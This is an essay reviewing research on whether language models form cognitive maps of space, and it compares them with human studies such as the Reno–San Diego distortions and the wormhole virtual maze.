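A correct answer can have several explanations too. *TurnBack* (2025) asked models to reverse a route and found that they often just reversed the order of the steps and swapped "north" with "south" and "left" with "right". This method, which the paper calls superficial, gives the right answer on a regular street grid without any knowledge of where other places are. Even accurate route reversal is therefore weak evidence that a model has a map.

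Changing the test conditions is more informative. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a small model scored 100% on finding routes, but between 6% and 15% after the researchers perturbed the roads, distances or directions. A non-linear probe could still predict the distance between two places from the model's activations with an average error of 0.85 kilometres, compared with 17.89 kilometres for a linear probe. Either the model stored the distances in a complicated form, or the non-linear probe computed much of the geometry itself.

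Failure after such a change can also mislead. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024) summarised the Manhattan taxi study as showing that a model gave near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map. Beckmann and colleagues later found that the model trained on random walks had a good map but often lost track of its position on it.

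Many of the best results of 2026 come from models that write down coordinates or search a written grid. A list of coordinates has a single consistent geometry. A model that uses one can calculate a shortcut it has never seen and can correct one entry when an object moves, so the list serves as a cognitive map. A written search is weaker evidence of a cognitive map, because it needs only the links between squares, which a cognitive graph also contains.

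It is debatable whether a written list counts as an *internal* representation. A person who sketches a town on paper and measures a distance with a ruler has used a map, but we learn little from this about what she remembers. Similarly, if a model does well only when it can write, we learn little about what it represents internally. GPT-5.5 solved most mazes with a little written reasoning but few without it, so it mostly needs the text to solve them.

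Momennejad and colleagues take a functionalist view, which defines an ability by what it does. On this view, a model could have a cognitive map even if its mechanism differs from the human one, just as an abacus and a calculator can both add. Their definition of a cognitive map also includes a network of acquaintances, which a narrower definition would call a cognitive graph. Some disagreements about whether models have cognitive maps are therefore about the meaning of the term.

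### Reno and San Diego

The argument from failure also assumes that people have accurate maps, and experiments have cast doubt on this for decades. In *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) asked people in San Diego, California, to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew a line to the north-east, but Reno is north-west of San Diego. People seem to have assumed that Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is mostly east of California.

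Stevens and Coupe explained such errors by modeling spatial memory as a hierarchy. In their model, people store the relation between two places directly only if both are in the same larger unit, such as a state. For places in different units, they infer the relation from how the units are related. This saves memory and usually gives the right answer. Tversky's *Distortions in memory for maps* (1981) likewise treats systematic distortions as consequences of normal processing rather than failures of it.

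Someone with these distortions could still have a map with a single geometry, which would put Reno in the same wrong place for every question. The next experiments tested whether people have such a map.

### A maze that no map can fit

Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, had people walk around a real room while a headset showed them a hedge maze with a home position and eight objects. In one version, two corridors contained an invisible "wormhole". When someone walked through one, the software turned the maze by 90 degrees and shifted it by 6 or 10 metres. The hedges looked the same on both sides, so nothing seemed to happen.

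The participants first explored the maze, then practised walking from home to each object along corridors without wormholes, which gave them enough information to place every object correctly. For the test, they walked to one object, the maze disappeared, and they had to walk straight to where they thought another object was.

A person with a consistent map built up from home would head for the object's true position. Someone who relied on the length and angle of each corridor would head about 45 degrees to one side, towards where the wormhole made the object seem to be. Someone who knew only which corridors connected would head in no particular direction.

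Ten people who had learned an ordinary version of the maze were off by an average of 4 degrees. Ten who had learned the wormhole version were off by 37 degrees in the direction of the wormhole, and eleven others in a second experiment were off by 42 degrees. When people walked from the first object to the second and later from the second to the first, the two directions should have been exactly opposite. In the wormhole maze, they were 75 degrees away from opposite in the first experiment and 86 in the second. People needed about as much practice to learn the impossible wormhole maze as the ordinary one, and only one participant in the two experiments reported noticing anything odd.

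### Cognitive graphs

Warren and colleagues conclude that people have a kind of cognitive graph they call a labelled graph. It records which places connect, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction, but does not fit these measurements into one set of coordinates.

Suppose a cactus is 4 metres north of home and a bookcase is 4 metres east. On any flat map, the two are √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 metres apart. If a wormhole makes the corridor between them only 2 metres long, no flat map can show all three lengths and the right angle at home. A labelled graph can, because it stores each measurement separately. A navigator notices no contradiction unless she compares the two routes from the bookcase to the cactus.

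Such a graph is enough to find new routes. In Chrastil and Warren (2014), *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, the routes and detours people took most often were ones they had not travelled while learning the maze. When several paths had the same number of links, people tended to choose the shortest in metres. A navigator can also take a rough shortcut across open ground by adding up the lengths and angles along a known route. So neither a new route nor an approximate shortcut proves that a person or model has a map with a single geometry.

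Warren and colleagues calculated that their results were more than 100 times as likely if people had a labelled graph as if they had an accurate map, but this ratio leaves out a third possibility, a distorted map. They argue against a distorted map because it would put each object in one place. A compromise between an object's two positions would have produced errors about halfway towards the wormhole, but the errors were 83% to 94% of the way there.

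The possibility that people can form both kinds of representation is harder to rule out. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence for each and suggests that the same person may have both maps and graphs and use one or the other depending on the place and the task. People might build a map of an ordinary maze and use a graph when no map fits. Warren and colleagues answer that both groups learned equally fast and that their shortcuts varied to a similar degree, but two different systems could also produce that result.

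Other experiments support the graph. *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge* (Ericson and Warren, 2020) compared four hypotheses using three virtual mazes and favoured the graph. *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020), a separate study with wormholes, found that a model without a single consistent geometry best fitted people's pointing errors.

These findings concern places too large to see all at once. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people use a single frame of reference to remember objects they can see together. The difference matters for comparisons with models because many tests use a single room or tabletop, where people may well have something close to a small map.

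### How much people differ

People differ widely in how well they find their way, and the averages don't show this. In the first wormhole experiment, 13 of 52 people could not learn their maze in the time allowed, including six who had the ordinary maze. The researchers excluded all 13, so the published results describe roughly the better three quarters of participants.

Even people who learn a place well are imprecise. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, people's average errors in judging direction ranged from 20 to 100 degrees. If a goal is 100 metres away, someone who walks that distance 30 degrees off course ends up about 52 metres from it (2 × 100 × sin 15°).

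Comparisons between models and people often rely on very few people, such as the one person in Frey's study or the three in Theory of Space. A small sample can show that a task is possible, but a model that scores below one good navigator may still do better than many other people.

The human experiments weaken the first step of the argument from failure, because models that give inconsistent answers about a large building may be answering as people do. But those experiments do not explain the gap in the Four Mountains Test, where the person still got 82% right from new viewpoints and no model got more than 39%.

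### Whether models make the same mistakes

If models and people represent places in similar ways, they should find the same questions hard and give similar wrong answers. Fulman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Stevens and Coupe's San Diego question and 13 others like it, ten times each. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on the seven questions where a larger region might mislead, and 86% of the time on the other seven. All three models got every question about Rome and Philadelphia wrong. People also tend to misjudge this pair, because they think of Europe as directly across from North America.

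This looks like the human error, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The models had to choose between north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Toronto is south-east of Portland, Oregon, but only 4 degrees off due east, so a small mistake can change the answer. Fulman and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the true direction got closer to due north, south, east or west. Testing pairs of cities at matching angles, some in misleading states and some not, would separate the effect of the states from the effect of the angle. The models are also old, and the study has no human answers to the same 14 questions.

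Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) made a more thorough comparison in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, giving short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, but people choosing between two answers were right only 58% of the time for nearby objects such as paintings, and 64% for distant ones such as cities. When the object was instead "in front of" Ali, they scored 67% and 75%. Turning around has the same effect whatever the object is, so someone reasoning purely from the geometry would do equally well with nearby and distant objects.

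Gemma-4-12b, the model that matched people best, tended to do worse on the kinds of problem that people found hard. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across 22 combinations of topic and question form. The match was only moderate for single questions within a topic, and many of the topics were not spatial, such as whether soup gets warmer. The differences in score between nearby and distant objects were also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

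The most accurate models were less like people, so a model can become less human-like by making fewer mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, while people averaged 71% and Gemma-4-12b 61%.

Studdiford and Lupyan also changed the activity of individual units inside models. Units that responded to the particular content of a problem did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than units that responded to its abstract structure. The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. Their only evidence for people is that their answers resemble the models', since the same experiment could not be run on human brains. They accept that uneven performance does not by itself rule out an underlying abstract ability, and this applies equally to models that fail spatial tests.

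Frey's results point the other way. He measured whether two observers got the same questions right, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which both were right or both were wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their scores. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.18 between pairs of models and 0.05 between the models and the person. Frey takes this to mean that the models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

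The comparison shows less than it appears to, because very different scores limit how often two observers can agree. The person got 86 of the 100 questions right. A model that got 30 right could agree with the person on at most 44 questions, if all 30 were among the person's 86 and all 14 of the person's mistakes were among the model's 70. Chance agreement would be 0.86 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.70, or about 0.36, so kappa could be no higher than about 0.13. Two models that each scored 30% could reach a kappa of 1.

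The choice of wrong answers is better evidence. In 10 of 14 wrong answers, the person picked the landscape most similar to the right one, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 250. The models spread their 1,092 wrong answers almost evenly over the three wrong options, as if similarity made no difference. However, all the wrong options in this test were close to the right answer, so a model with a coarse map might have been unable to tell which was closest. Repeating the analysis with options at very different distances from the right answer would show whether Gemini's mistakes favor the closer options when the differences are large enough to detect.

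### Shared concepts of place

Language models do not learn about places independently of people, so the mistakes they share with people do not show that different kinds of mind arrive at the same concepts of place. Fulman and colleagues point out that the text these models learn from contains human misconceptions and simplified geography, so a model could repeat the error about Toronto without grouping cities by country itself. Models trained without human descriptions are a cleaner test, and in one case this different way of learning led to a different way of grouping places. The taxi model trained on random walks gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, whereas people, on Stevens and Coupe's account, group places by region.

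### Four positions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that generative AI has statistics where it needs understanding. His *Statistics versus Understanding* argues that "foundation models" have never provided a reliable foundation. Another of his essays is titled *Generative AI's crippling failure to induce robust models of the world*. The word "robust" matters because a system can have a model of the world that works only under familiar conditions. The shortest-paths taxi model fits this description well, since it failed on almost any detour, but the random-walks model fits it less well. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus also says that large language models have reached a point of diminishing returns. Recent spatial results give little support to that claim, since scores on drawing floor plans rose quickly in 2026.

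Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked in their title whether spatial cognition emerges in leading models, and they answered "Not yet". They warn against assuming that a system good at some tasks must be good at related ones. The models they tested in 2024 were excellent at some tests of attention and memory but close to chance at tasks that many animals manage. On this view, a model's intelligence may be organised differently from an animal's, and we can infer little about its ability in mazes from its ability in mathematics, or the reverse. The better scores of 2026 show that models can do more of these tasks without a body, but several of those scores came from writing out coordinates or grids, a method that rats do not use.

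Momennejad and colleagues judge a system by whether it can adapt its plans when the places, links or rewards change. They say they did not set out to compare models with people and do not assume that models are human-like. Their standard avoids many of the difficulties with human comparisons, and a model can meet it by an unusual method. Researchers still need to find out why a model failed, because a planner that misreads the picture will also adapt badly.

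Others think the remaining gap is largely perceptual and is closing. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (2026) tracked several kinds of error in how models describe scenes. Only one remained significant in multimodal models: spatial dependence, in which a model relies on different parts of the picture than people do. But describing a scene is much easier than mapping it, so this is little evidence about how well models represent layout. Theory of Space supports the view better, because GPT-5.2 did far better with text descriptions of the rooms than with pictures of them.

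If this view is right, a model that matches people at extracting depth and orientation from pictures should also roughly match them at working out how a scene looks from other viewpoints and at detecting moved objects. A model that passed a check on depth in the Four Mountains Test but still failed when the camera moved would be strong evidence against this view.
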